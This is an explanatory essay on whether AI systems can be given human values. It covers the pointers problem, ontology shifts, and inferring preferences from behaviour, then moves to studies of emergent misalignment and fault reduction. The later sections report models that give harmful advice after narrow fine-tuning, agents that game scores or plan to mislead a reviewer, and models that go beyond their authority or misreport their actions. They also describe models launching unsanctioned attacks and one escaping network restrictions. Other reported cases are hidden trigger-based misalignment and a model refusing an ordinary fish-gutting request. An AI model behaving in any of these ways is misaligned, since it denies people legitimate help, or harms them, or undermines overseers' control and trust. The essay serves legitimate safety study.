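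An observer can't infer such values from the person's behaviour, because none of the person's choices affects those strangers. De Font-Reaulx similarly starts from the premise that humans care about much more than they can show through their actions, so an AI must infer the rest from a limited sample.

Asking people directly can also go wrong. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. In some of these worlds, a genocide is taking place in an obscure country. Most pictures of these worlds don't show the genocide, so the person ranks those worlds as highly as worlds without one. A few pictures include news reports of mass graves, and the person ranks those worlds low. The AI may conclude that people want to keep mass graves out of the news.

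The AI could instead describe the actions it might take and ask people to rank those. This would work if people could predict the consequences, but they have too little processing power and their models of the world are often wrong. Some actions might not fit into their models at all, just as genetic engineering would not have fit into a premodern thinker's.

Wentworth's most difficult case is a person who wants ghosts to actually be happy, so tricking the person into believing that they are would not be enough. If the AI uses the person's own model of the world, it will make bad predictions, because that model contains ghosts. If it uses a better model, without ghosts, the person's utility function loses one of its inputs.

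Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, strengthens the example in *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021), because some readers saw no problem with it, since nobody has to make ghosts happy if there aren't any. Suppose you and nearly everyone you know try to please the ghosts of your ancestors, and this is your reason for being honest, working hard and not murdering your relatives. Then you learn that ghosts don't exist. You might keep the rules and drop the explanation. You might drop the rules too and keep only what you never justified by ghosts, such as physical pleasure, beauty and dancing. Or you might try to work out which rules you would have come to accept anyway. You might not trust your first reaction, and might want help thinking it through. The phrase "what this person values" is still as short as before, but it is no longer obvious what it refers to.

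Demski also gives a more everyday example. Many psychologists believe that depression is a set of phenomena that reinforce one another, although people talk about it as a single hidden condition. Suppose people could think of it only as a single condition and asked an AI to get rid of it, but the AI modelled all the separate phenomena and had no concept that united them. The AI shouldn't try to convince people that depression is gone, and it would waste its better understanding if it adopted their cruder model.

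One solution is to translate human concepts into the AI's as faithfully as possible. Demski thinks this is nearly right but notes that there may be no good translation. He suggests that an AI should use models that people themselves would trust to track what they care about. For example, a patient may trust an outstanding psychiatrist to judge how depressed they are more accurately than they could themselves, without sharing the psychiatrist's theory. This approach doesn't need a shared concept, but it requires people to distinguish an AI that tracks the truth from one that is merely good at persuading them.

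### When an AI revises its picture of the world

The same problem can arise inside a single agent. An agent's ontology is the set of things that its model treats as existing. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) considers an agent whose goal refers to things in its ontology. If the agent replaces that ontology with a better one, its goal may no longer be well defined. It then has to resolve this ontological crisis before it can plan how to achieve the goal.

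Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* illustrates this with an AI that wants as much diamond as possible. The example uses diamond because it seems easy to define: count the carbon atoms bonded to four others. *Ontology identification*, another version of the entry, describes an agent with practically unlimited computing power whose hypotheses are all simulations of atomic physics as people understood it in 1900. All of these hypotheses would be false in our universe, because its physics is nuclear and quantum-mechanical.

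Suppose a more flexible agent first treats carbon atoms as basic objects and then discovers nuclear physics. Its new model contains protons, neutrons and electrons, but its goal is still defined in terms of carbon atoms. A chemist would identify a carbon atom by the six protons in its nucleus. The agent needs a rule that leads it to identify carbon atoms the same way, and its programmers have to supply that rule before they know what the new physics will be.

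This example matters for the argument from pointing because it shows that even a target with a one-line definition, such as diamond, can become hard to point at once the agent changes its ontology. According to B′3, more complex values are harder to point at. Complexity could still make the problem worse, since a change of ontology could affect more parts of a goal that refers to friendship, fairness and consciousness than of a goal that refers only to carbon.

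One reviewer of Wentworth's post sketched a rule for carrying a goal over to a new model. The reviewer starts with a loose model that contains the things people value, and with a reward r₀ for each of its states. A more detailed model qualifies as a hypothesis only if it comes with a map ι from its own states to states of the loose model. The reward for a detailed state s is then

r(s) = r₀(ι(s))

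In the diamond example, ι would take an arrangement of protons, neutrons and electrons and return the corresponding arrangement of atoms. The agent could learn new physics without changing what it wants. But the loose model never changes, so it has to be flexible enough to fit whatever the world turns out to be like.

In *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), an episode of the podcast AXRP, Armstrong, an alignment researcher, connected this problem with the worry that an AI's capabilities might generalise more easily than its values. Part of gaining capabilities is acquiring a better world model. If the model improves while the goals keep their original definitions, he expects things to go "hideously wrong". If developers can make the goals change along with the model, they have solved part of the alignment problem.

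### Whether different minds share concepts

Under the more optimistic natural abstraction hypothesis, different minds that learn about the same world will mostly arrive at the same high-level concepts. Wentworth gives the example of trees. The same pattern occurs in many places on Earth, and examining one tree gives information about others. An alien or an AI with a radically different world model would still find the pattern useful for prediction, so it could recognise what people mean by "tree".

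If most of what people value is like this, ghosts are an exception. A commenter on Wentworth's post expected that a general method could match concepts between models with relatively few failures. Ideally, the method would return an error when it found no match, rather than the wrong concept. People would then have to decide what to do about ghosts, but the AI would not quietly replace them with something else.

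Language models provide some evidence for shared concepts. The short programs that Vergara-Browne and colleagues found in 2026 suggest that pretrained models already contain much of what many tasks require. However, those programs often take a few kilobytes, or tens of thousands of bits, which is about a thousand times the 20 bits in the idealised example. Shorter programs may exist, but these results don't show that a real model's concepts have 20-bit addresses.

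These models also learned from text that people wrote, so they may have human concepts because people supplied them rather than because the world leads every learner to the same ones. Human concepts acquired this way are still useful to developers of language models, but they are weaker evidence for the hypothesis and offer little reassurance about a system that forms most of its concepts through its own experiments. Tests of shared concepts also cover only preferences people can describe, so even perfect results wouldn't prove that an AI's concept of value matches ours.

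One commenter noted that physicists have kept words such as "electricity" and "gravity" through successive theories but used them for somewhat different things. An AI with a better theory might likewise keep our words and change what they refer to. But the changes in physics didn't change most everyday judgements. For example, people who disagreed about the nature of gravity still agreed that a dropped cup would fall.

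Even if the hypothesis is true, it mainly gives us reason to expect that an AI will have the relevant concepts. The commenter who explained MIRI's view thought that some targets, such as corrigibility, might be easier than human values mainly because an AI is more likely to have a natural concept of them. But "what people call good" and "what raters reward" could be natural concepts too, so naturalness doesn't solve the problem of choosing the right one. Both are useful for predicting what people do, and during training "what raters reward" predicts the scores better than anything else.

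### Inferring values from behaviour

Instead of choosing a concept, developers might try pointing at a person, with an instruction such as "find out what this person is trying to achieve". In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove that watching the person isn't enough to carry out this instruction, even for a system that prefers simple explanations.

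They describe a person's behaviour by a policy π, which specifies what the person does in every possible situation. A reward function R gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1, according to how much the person wants it. A planner p turns a reward function into a policy. The planner includes all of the person's intelligence, habits and biases, so that

p(R) = π

The AI sees π and has to infer both p and R. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the AI already knows π perfectly, including what the person would do in situations that never occur, so further observation can't help it.

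Suppose Tom wants to catch the eight o'clock train but always underestimates how long the walk takes, so he misses it. Several pairs of planner and reward function produce exactly the same behaviour:

| Planner | Reward function | What the pair implies about Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Plans sensibly but underestimates the walk | High for catching the train | He wants the train and makes a mistake |
| Produces Tom's actual behaviour whatever the reward is | Zero for everything | He wants nothing |
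| Takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever Tom actually does, 0 for anything else | He wants to do exactly what he does |

Most people would choose the explanation in the top row. Armstrong and Mindermann call the other two pairs degenerate. In one, the planner contains all the information about Tom's behaviour, and in the other, the reward function does. Any reward function fits any policy, given a planner that ignores the reward and outputs that policy. An AI that knew nothing about planners could therefore go badly wrong. Whatever it did, there would be some possible reward function for which its shortfall was at least half the largest possible shortfall.

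Problems of this kind often disappear if the learner prefers simple hypotheses, a preference known as Occam's razor. This one doesn't. Running a planner on a reward function gives the behaviour, so a pair that fits can't be much simpler than the behaviour itself:

K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + c

A short program can also build either degenerate pair from the behaviour. It only has to wrap the policy in a planner that ignores its input, or in a reward function that checks whether an action is the one the policy would choose. So

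K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(π) + c′

Together, the two inequalities show that some degenerate pair is at most c + c′ bits more complex than the simplest pair that fits. Both constants are small in any reasonable programming language, though one could design an unreasonable language in which the sensible pair can be written in one bit. Armstrong and Mindermann also show that measures of complexity that include running time don't solve the problem.

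The sensible pair also has a mirror image. Let −p be the planner that does with any reward function what p would do with its negative. Then

−p(−R) = p(R) = π

On this explanation, Tom wants to miss the train but is so bad at getting what he wants that he behaves like someone trying to catch it. Reversing two signs takes only a few bits, so the reversed pair is about as simple as the sensible one. A simplicity prior therefore hardly distinguishes a person's reward function from its opposite.

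Armstrong and Mindermann suspect that the sensible pair is also much more complex than the degenerate ones. Suppose describing the sensible pair took 1,000 bits more than describing the behaviour, while describing a degenerate pair took 20 bits more. A simplicity prior would then favour the degenerate pair by a factor of 2^980, or about 10^295.

They suspect this because a sensible pair has to specify a lot. In one experiment they discuss, how much people would pay for goods was affected by the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's planner would have to say how strong such a bias is in every situation. People also disagree about what counts as a bias. Americans and Indians have given systematically different explanations of the same behaviour, and some participants in an experiment on rational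 choice changed their minds after hearing arguments for the other answer. A particular sensible pair therefore seems to include many choices that the behaviour doesn't determine.

### Whether Occam's razor might be enough

The claim that the sensible pair is more complex than the degenerate ones is a conjecture, and a critic argued in a forum exchange that the paper doesn't adequately support it. In the critic's view, the evidence about biases shows that the sensible pair is complex, but not that it is more complex than the behaviour, which is also complex. The shortest program that produces Tom's behaviour might run a sensible planner on a sensible reward function. If so, the shortest description of a degenerate pair would contain the sensible pair, because a degenerate pair contains the behaviour. A search for simple explanations would then find the sensible pair first. The critic didn't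 believe this hypothesis but thought nobody had ruled it out.

Armstrong answered that the sensible pair determines both the behaviour and how biased each action is, which varies between situations. In the degenerate pairs, the bias is zero everywhere or, if both signs are reversed in the greedy pair, the same at every step. He compared this to two compressed files, one that unpacks to an image and another that unpacks to the same image plus a second, complicated one. The second file must be larger unless the second image can easily be worked out from the first. Someone might find a simple way to derive people's biases from their behaviour alone, but he took the failure so far as evidence that there isn't one.

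The critic also thought that the argument proved too much, because it would apply equally to physics, where Occam's razor works. Physicists explain events by combining laws with initial conditions, and one could presumably invert both so that the changes cancel out. Armstrong replied that physicists are trying to predict what happens, which corresponds to working out Tom's policy. They could finish that task with unlimited data and reasoning, but an AI that had fully worked out Tom's policy would still have to decide what he wants. The critic was not persuaded, because physicists also want to know what would have happened under other conditions, which requires separating the laws from the initial conditions.

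The critic is right that the conjecture remains unproved. But even if the hypothesis about the shortest program were true, it would help less than it seems to. The sensible pair and the degenerate pairs would then be about equally complex, differing by at most a few bits in either direction. The choice between two reasonable programming languages can change the length of a description by far more than that, so it could decide which explanation ranked as simplest. The hypothesis also doesn't rule out the mirror image, because a planner that looks for the lowest reward takes no longer to describe than one that looks for the highest.

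People nevertheless judge one another's motives all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", which are beliefs about what people tend to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Observation alone can't supply these assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann leave open how long an adequate set of them would be, and hope that a minimal set will work when combined with enough data.

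A language model might absorb such assumptions from the many sentences in which people explain one another's behaviour, such as "he wanted to catch the train but left too late". But writing is also behaviour, so by the theorem these sentences alone can't determine what people want. The learner also has to assume that people usually describe motives correctly. That assumption is short and plausible, but a learner that relies on it completely may learn "what people call good" rather than what is good.

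Looking inside the person could also help, but it raises the problem of finding the right address again. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker game in which Alice has a full house and Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens. Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice calls, which ends the hand. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the tens. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this situation, yet they lead to the same action. Someone who could read Alice's algorithm would see whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, but they would first have to know which parts of her brain represent cards and which represent Bob.

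An AI that identified the right reward function could still pursue it in an unwelcome way. A person who isn't fully rational gets less of what they want than they would by choosing perfectly. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that an AI maximising the person's reward could therefore increase it by overriding their decisions, perhaps through propaganda or drugs, and turning the person into a perfect maximiser of that reward. Their model doesn't include concepts such as self-determination, which would give the AI a reason to leave people in charge of their own choices.

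*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019) describes a model trained towards the opposite of what its raters wanted. Researchers at OpenAI were using human ratings to train a language model when a change to their code accidentally reversed the sign of the reward, so training favoured whatever the raters would have scored lowest. The model still wrote fluent English, but because the instructions told raters to give very low scores to sexually explicit text, it soon produced nothing else. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished. The raters' preferences were as complex as before, and the learned reward still contained all the information about them, but one wrong sign was enough to invert the target. Anyone who read the output could see that something had gone wrong. If the model had instead learned to pursue high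 ratings for their own sake, its output would have looked fine to the raters.

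## How well developers can steer a model's values

The argument from absolute complexity depends on B3, the premise that nobody understands how to shift an AI's values toward anything specific. Nobody in the 2024 thread estimated how much developers can steer those values. Researchers have since measured how much information it takes to change a language model's behavior, how far such a change spreads, and how well training can reduce a specific fault. All these measurements are of behavior, so developers could control what a model does in tests well even if B3 is true of its values.

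### How little information redirects a model

A model that has only learned to predict text does badly on many tests, even when it already contains most of what the answers require. Vergara-Browne and colleagues estimated how much information a developer has to add by finding short programs that use the model's weights to reach a given score. Some programs contain a compressed prompt that goes before each question. Others contain compressed examples and train the model on them before it answers. The longest contain extra parameters to attach to the model.

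On a test of grade-school mathematics, three pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without help. A program of 4,358 bits (545 bytes, about the size of a short paragraph of plain text) raised the score of the largest, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. The models needed more information to follow precise instructions, and reached their best scores only with programs slightly longer than 10^7 bits, or 1.25 megabytes.

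The programs can be this short because pretraining has supplied the rest. The smaller Olmo3-7B's best score in mathematics was 1.1% with random weights, compared with 67.6% after pretraining. Post-training then makes the same abilities much easier to reach. Before post-training, Olmo3-7B needed a program of about 2.5 × 10^7 bits to reach its best score on following instructions. Afterwards, making the program longer than 10^4 bits made hardly any difference. Part of that drop may be due to practice, because the model's developers had included training data for both tests in post-training.

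Yudkowsky used 13,333 bits as a stand-in for what might have to go into an AI's preferences. The programs for following instructions hold about 750 times as much, so B3 can't depend on a shortage of information. Developers can easily put millions of bits into a model's behaviour, but the later bits improve it much less than the early ones. To get from 72.2% to 78.4% in mathematics, Olmo3-32B needed a program about 275 times as long, and even the largest programs did not raise its score much further. If value is fragile, an AI's values might have to be right in the details that take the most bits to supply.

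These lengths are upper bounds, so even shorter programs could be enough to steer a model. But Vergara-Browne and colleagues count only the length of the finished program, not the search that produced it, in which they tried many settings and used training problems with known answers. A short program that gave a model good values might exist and be as hard to find as a cryptographic key. The score is also an average over questions like those in the test, so it doesn't measure how the model handles very different ones. And solving sums is an ability, which a model could use to pursue almost any goal. The researchers write of "adapting" models rather than "aligning" them, to avoid confusion with AI safety.

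### What else a small change moves

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, specialised set of examples. In 2025 Betley and colleagues reported fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o only on computer code with security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, as Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) recount in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. It told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money, and spoke in favour of eradicating humanity. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, and they have since produced it with bad medical advice, with training that rewarded cheating on harmless tasks, and even with examples of unusual taste in art and music.

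The finding bears on the word "specific" in B3, because the training examples showed one narrow kind of bad behaviour and the model's conduct changed in many other ways. Soligo and colleagues argue in *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard*, a 2026 conference paper, that it is harder to make a model misbehave on one task alone than to make it misbehave broadly. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule in the hope that training would settle on a narrower solution, but they found no strong runs that fitted the training examples equally well and left the model better behaved elsewhere. A developer who can change a model a great deal but can't confine the change to one trait has only part of the ability that, according to B3, developers lack.

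Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reply that the spread follows a pattern, which one can predict before the fine-tuning begins. They took 822 prompts that people had sent to chatbots, keeping only those that could plausibly get a harmful answer. As the original model read each prompt, they recorded its activations, the numbers a network computes on the way to its output. They then measured how far each prompt was from the fine-tuning data:

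distance = 1 − cos(a, c)

Here a is the list of activations for the prompt, c is the average of these lists over the fine-tuning prompts, and cos measures how closely a and c point in the same direction. After fine-tuning, another model rated the answers for "evilness" from 0 to 100. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and evilness was −0.73. A value of −1 would mean answers always became less evil as the distance grew. Before fine-tuning, the correlation was only −0.07.

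The correlation of −0.73 somewhat overstates how well the method works. Li and colleagues sorted the prompts by distance, put them in groups of up to 20 and averaged the ratings within each group, which removes much of the noise in single answers. They also reported the layer of each network with the strongest correlation, though the correlation held across many layers. The rating model agreed only moderately with a human annotator (a correlation of 0.60). The pattern is still strong enough to count against the idea that the effects of fine-tuning spread unpredictably. Zhang and colleagues similarly found that activations recorded before fine-tuning could predict how well aligned a model's answers would be afterwards.

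Li and colleagues also tested whether the format of the training examples matters. They rewrote bad medical advice as computer functions that returned the same advice, and rewrote insecure code as answers to people asking for help. Changing the format but keeping the content reduced the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average. So a developer who wants to instil a good trait can't assume that the content of the training examples alone will determine how the model generalises.

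The fine-tuned models were also sensitive to wording. When Li and colleagues added a few random tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads) to the end of a question, the average evilness of the answers to that question varied by between 51 and 74 points, depending on the model. Distance from the training data hardly predicted these changes. A measure fitted to predict them did better, with correlations between 0.53 and 0.75. A person's view of violence would not seem settled if it depended on stray characters at the end of a sentence, and it is similarly doubtful that these models had acquired settled bad values.

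### How much of the effect is real

Some of the reported misalignment comes from the way people test for it. Most studies, following Betley and colleagues, ask a model a few open-ended questions and have another model judge the answers. In *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, Hao and Andrews (2026) fine-tuned a small model on benign datasets, and the usual test still registered emergent misalignment. When they read the answers themselves, they found that the test was counting several types of response that weren't emergent.

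Evidence that the damage is easy to repair has had similar problems. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a handful of good examples at first seemed to undo the misalignment almost immediately, but most of that effect turned out to come from the length of the responses in the training data. Once the experimenters had evened out the lengths, they could switch the same model between misaligned and aligned repeatedly. Developers can evidently move such a model in either direction, but neither change seems to have a lasting effect.

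Domingues and colleagues built a more careful test. It has 3,202 questions covering eight kinds of misconduct, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy, which is telling people what they want to hear. They leave out questions from the subject a model was fine-tuned on, and for nearly every harmful dataset they train a second model on the same prompts with good answers. If r is the rate of some misconduct before fine-tuning and r′ the rate afterwards, the shift is

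Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

A model that deceives in 20% of cases before fine-tuning and in 60% afterwards has a shift of 0.4/0.8, or 0.5. A shift of 0 means no change, and a shift of 1 means the model now misbehaves every time.

They fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 datasets, and the average shifts differed enormously:

| Model | Average shift | Change in capability, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
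| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | +0.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 |

The models trained on good answers hardly changed, so the harmful answers, not the questions, caused the shifts. But Ministral also lost some competence, which can make a model look worse behaved. Qwen3.8 showed a near-zero shift, but Domingues and colleagues suggest that their fine-tuning method may have reached less of that model's unusual architecture. If so, the result reveals little about how resistant the model's values are to change. They also ran each combination only once, so nobody knows how much the shifts would vary between runs.

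Emergent misalignment therefore looks real, but it is large in some models and absent in others, with no clear relation to model size. It is partly predictable from the data. For B3, this means a developer would have to test each new model to find out how far a push spreads in it.

### Whether good traits come as a bundle

Yudkowsky's reaction to the first study was more hopeful than many people expected. *On Emergent Misalignment*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes him as saying that he wouldn't have predicted the result and that it was "possibly" the best AI news of 2025 so far. He reasoned that if teaching a model to write insecure code also makes it praise violence, then good things must have become tangled up inside the model, in something like a single central preference. Developers could then shift all of them together by changing the behaviour they can see. He compared this to pushing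 a solid blob, which moves in one piece and so is easier to push than parts joined loosely by string.

A bundle of this kind would weaken the repaired form of the argument from absolute complexity, in which developers have some control over an AI's values but too little. Human values would be just as complex, but developers would have far fewer separate things to get right. If training has a 99% chance of getting each of 1,000 independent features right, it gets all of them right in only about 1 case in 23,000. If the same features moved together in ten independent groups, each with a 99% chance of being right, training would get all of them right about 90% of the time (0.99^10).

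The evidence since then supports only a loose bundle. A technique from 2025 extracts a "misalignment direction" from a model's activations, and Soligo and colleagues had reported that models misaligned by different datasets had nearly the same direction. Li and colleagues found this for medical and financial advice, where the directions had a cosine similarity of 0.77 in one model. Between medical advice and insecure code, the similarity was −0.04, which means that the two had nothing in common. They then tried to repair a model fine-tuned on bad medical advice by removing a direction from its activations:

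| Direction removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | 4.5% |
| The model's own | 1.3% |
| The one from insecure code | 15.3% |

The direction derived from insecure code made the model more than three times worse. If one central feature controlled whether the model was good or evil, this direction should have helped.

Domingues and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the models' behavior. The eight kinds of misconduct do not all rise and fall together, so a single number is not enough to predict a model's whole profile. The rate of bad answers to Betley and colleagues' original eight questions leaves about 40% of the variation in misconduct unexplained. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates of bad answers, 68% differed by more than 0.2 on at least one kind of misconduct. Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code produced no misaligned answers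 to the original questions but increased discrimination.

Li and colleagues also doubt a common explanation of the effect, that fine-tuning gives a model an evil persona. When they instructed ordinary models to act evil, the average correlation between distance and evilness fell to −0.08. However, the correlations for the four models they tested ranged from −0.66 to +0.69, and in one model, prompting and fine-tuning produced almost the same pattern.

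Yudkowsky had several reservations about his good news. He thought the tangle reflected how poorly organised language models still are, comparing them to someone who has memorised a million routes through a town without forming a map. He expected a superintelligence to separate its knowledge from its preferences, so he thought the tangle would not change the final outcome but would give people more time to get useful work from AIs that hadn't turned on them. He also warned that if developers train an AI not to improve itself and other pressures eventually overcome that training, the tangle might make the AI turn bad in general, "like a rebellious teenager". Another reader, Karl Smith, pointed out that the misalignment had not appeared when the users in the training data asked for the bad code. He took this to suggest that the model distinguished helping the user from harming them, and that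 its traits were less tangled than Yudkowsky thought.

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, drew the opposite lesson. He already knew that training models to be helpful and harmless generalised well, but not that training could also generalise badly and in surprising ways. He inferred that pretraining may determine more of a model's final values than people had assumed. If so, correcting a mistake would be more expensive, because developers would have to change the longest and costliest stage of training.

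The online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* discusses the finding in *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?* and counts it as a positive but minor update, for two reasons. First, the "goodness" inside a model is probably only a correlate of real goodness. It might give too much weight to social consensus, for example. Some models have refused to explain how to gut a fish because they classed the request as unethical. The second reason is B3, adapted to language models. Even if a model had a perfect concept of goodness, nobody knows how to make an AI robustly pursue one chosen concept and keep pursuing it as it becomes more intelligent.

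### Reducing faults on purpose

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) describe a deliberate attempt to improve models, unlike the training that produces emergent misalignment. They chose ten faults that already had tests, including deception, sycophancy, power seeking, inventing facts and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals). They set AI agents to work on each fault. For up to 48 hours, an agent would repeatedly propose a training method, apply it to a small model for about 30 minutes and receive a score.

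Chen and colleagues scored each method by how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result it closed, taking the geometric mean across three to five tests. A method that closed 40% of the gap on two tests and none of it on a third therefore scored zero. They also rejected methods that significantly reduced the model's general ability, and they forbade the agents to copy answers from a stronger model.

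The agents found methods that reduced all ten faults. The leading method for each fault also beat the untrained model on a further test the agents had never seen. In simulated conversations of one, three and five turns, the chosen methods beat the untrained model on almost every fault, and they worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. But they left much of the problem in place. In experiments where Chen and colleagues removed parts of their setup to see which ones mattered, even the complete versions closed only 23% to 29% of the gap for sycophancy.

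For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method. They supplied ideas for seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven, since the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Giving the agents a human idea to start from did not change how well they did.

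People can steer successfully without understanding how, so B3 does not guarantee C2, the conclusion that an AI is unlikely to have human values. Like cattle breeders, the agents can select what works without knowing why it works, and they can test a new method every half hour. Picking the best of 150 methods supplies only about seven bits of information, but the examples each method trains on can supply far more. If such a search works, it can make C2 less likely even if B3 remains true.

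It can also select for the wrong thing, as Alice did when she chose cells by the taste of the tissue. Chen and colleagues found that when the agents worked towards only one test, the improvement didn't carry over to other tests. The methods generalised when several tests checked for the same fault in different ways. For jailbreaks, one test disguised a harmful request as role play and another reworded it. Presumably, a model trained towards a single test can learn just to pass that test, and each additional test rules out some of the things it could learn instead of the intended trait.

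Chen and colleagues also tried something closer to what an AI company does. They had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 design training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Sonnet had to reduce all ten faults together because fixing one can make another worse. It worked for about 60 hours and made more than 50 attempts, and its best dataset contained only about 2,400 examples. The resulting model scored 65% in an automated audit of its conduct, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which had received Anthropic's full alignment training. However, the early version had already received some training with alignment in mind. Sonnet was also optimising for the audit score this time, so it is unclear how the model would have scored on a different audit.

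These results are the best evidence here against a strong reading of B3, that developers can't move a model towards any specific trait. They cover faults that people can already name and measure. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks. They also list unknown and rare faults as an unsolved problem, because an agent has nothing to work towards without a test.

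The agents' behavior also illustrates how incomplete developers' control is. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, which had full alignment training, and they knew the rules of the experiment, but they cheated in 39 of 1,601 cases. Most of these agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance, but some planned how to describe a forbidden dataset so that the reviewer would accept it. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from cheating.

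### A model that exceeded its authority

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October in ChatGPT and its programming assistant Codex. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that, in internal tests, the model sometimes went beyond what it was authorised to do without checking back. It was also more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always accurately report what it had done. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on either count.

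Staying within one's authority is a much simpler target than human values, and it is close to what people mean by corrigibility. OpenAI wanted this trait, tested for it and had strong commercial reasons to achieve it, yet the new model was worse at it than the old one. Digital Trends, in *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, adds that OpenAI still planned to investigate the cause of the decline. If OpenAI has to investigate why its model became less obedient, it does not yet understand how to steer that trait reliably, as B3 claims.

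The reports suggest that one possible reason is a conflict between two traits developers want. GPT-6.1 Astra had improved at avoiding what OpenAI calls model laziness, the tendency to stop before a task is finished. Jain described a difficult balance between keeping an agent within its permitted scope and letting it push through obstacles. Some obstacles are deliberate limits. An agent that can't open a database may have met a technical fault or may lack permission, and training that rewards it for finishing the job could teach it to find another way in either case. The picture of good traits as one bundle doesn't account for such conflicts.

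The model's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had already shown related problems. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, put it through simulated cybersecurity exercises. Eastern Eye, in *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, reports that GPT-6 Astra carried out an unsanctioned attack on the simulated software supply chain in 29.2% of runs. The figure was 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, which AISI tested on a smaller set. In some runs, GPT-6 Astra kept attacking after being told that anything not listed was out of bounds.

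In its reasoning, the model sometimes worked out that an action was outside its permitted scope and then took the action anyway, on the grounds that it was harmless or that nobody had explicitly forbidden it. In those cases the model had the relevant concept and applied it correctly, but the concept didn't determine what it did. The people at MIRI who told Barnett that the hard part was getting an AI to care had predicted failures of this kind.

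AISI also cautioned that it ran these exercises without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and that the model may have behaved differently because it suspected a simulation. An agent that thinks nothing is at stake has a better excuse for calling an attack harmless. But OpenAI had a comparable incident outside any such exercise. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that on 20 September, a different model in training was supposed to work offline but got around its network restrictions and used a public chatbot. Monitoring software flagged this after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. It then paused training and other work involving tool use with its most powerful models.

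If these episodes count as evidence for B3, Chen and colleagues' results should count as evidence against it. The two are compatible. Developers can reduce a fault they have a good test for, and they can detect when a new model has got worse. But they apparently can't yet train a more capable model and be confident in advance that it will keep the traits of the last one.

### From conduct to values

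Good behaviour in tests can be strong evidence or no evidence at all. Suppose a model has flawed values, and in any one test the flaw shows with probability q. It then passes n independent tests with probability (1 − q)^n. If a model with sound values would always pass, a clean record multiplies the odds in favour of sound values by

1 / (1 − q)^n

If a model with flawed values has a 1% chance of failing each test, passing 500 tests multiplies the odds that a model's values are good by about 150. If the flaw appears only in situations that nobody tests, that chance is zero, and the odds don't change however many tests the model passes. Today's successes should therefore reassure someone who expects flawed values to show early, but someone who expects an AI to behave well until it can seize power will learn little from them.

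Some flaws do escape ordinary tests. Domingues and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Dubiński and others, who found that some common remedies for emergent misalignment only hide it. The treated models pass the standard tests but still misbehave when a prompt contains the right trigger. This can happen without any scheming. Training corrected the models' behaviour only in the situations it covered, just as each of Yudkowsky's patches to the outcome pump dealt with only one course of events.

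Bad behaviour is easier to interpret in one respect, because a single clear case shows that a model doesn't reliably follow the intended rule. But it doesn't show what the model values instead, if it values anything consistently. For example, the models whose evilness depended on a few random tokens behaved badly, but it would be odd to say they had evil goals. A wrong answer can also come from ignorance, which is why Domingues and colleagues measured competence separately.

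The commenter who explained MIRI's view of pointers required that an AI's search for plans refer to the right concept. Tests of conduct check this only indirectly, by showing whether the AI's plans are consistent with that concept. They are more informative when the intended value and its likely substitutes would lead to different actions, as with the table of medicines, tonics and faulty programs. Developers could also repeat the tests after training a model on something unrelated, since a value that disappears after a few hours of training on programming was not very secure. Recording activations may eventually help as well. So far it has been used to predict where fine-tuned models will misbehave, but nobody has used it to identify a model's values directly.

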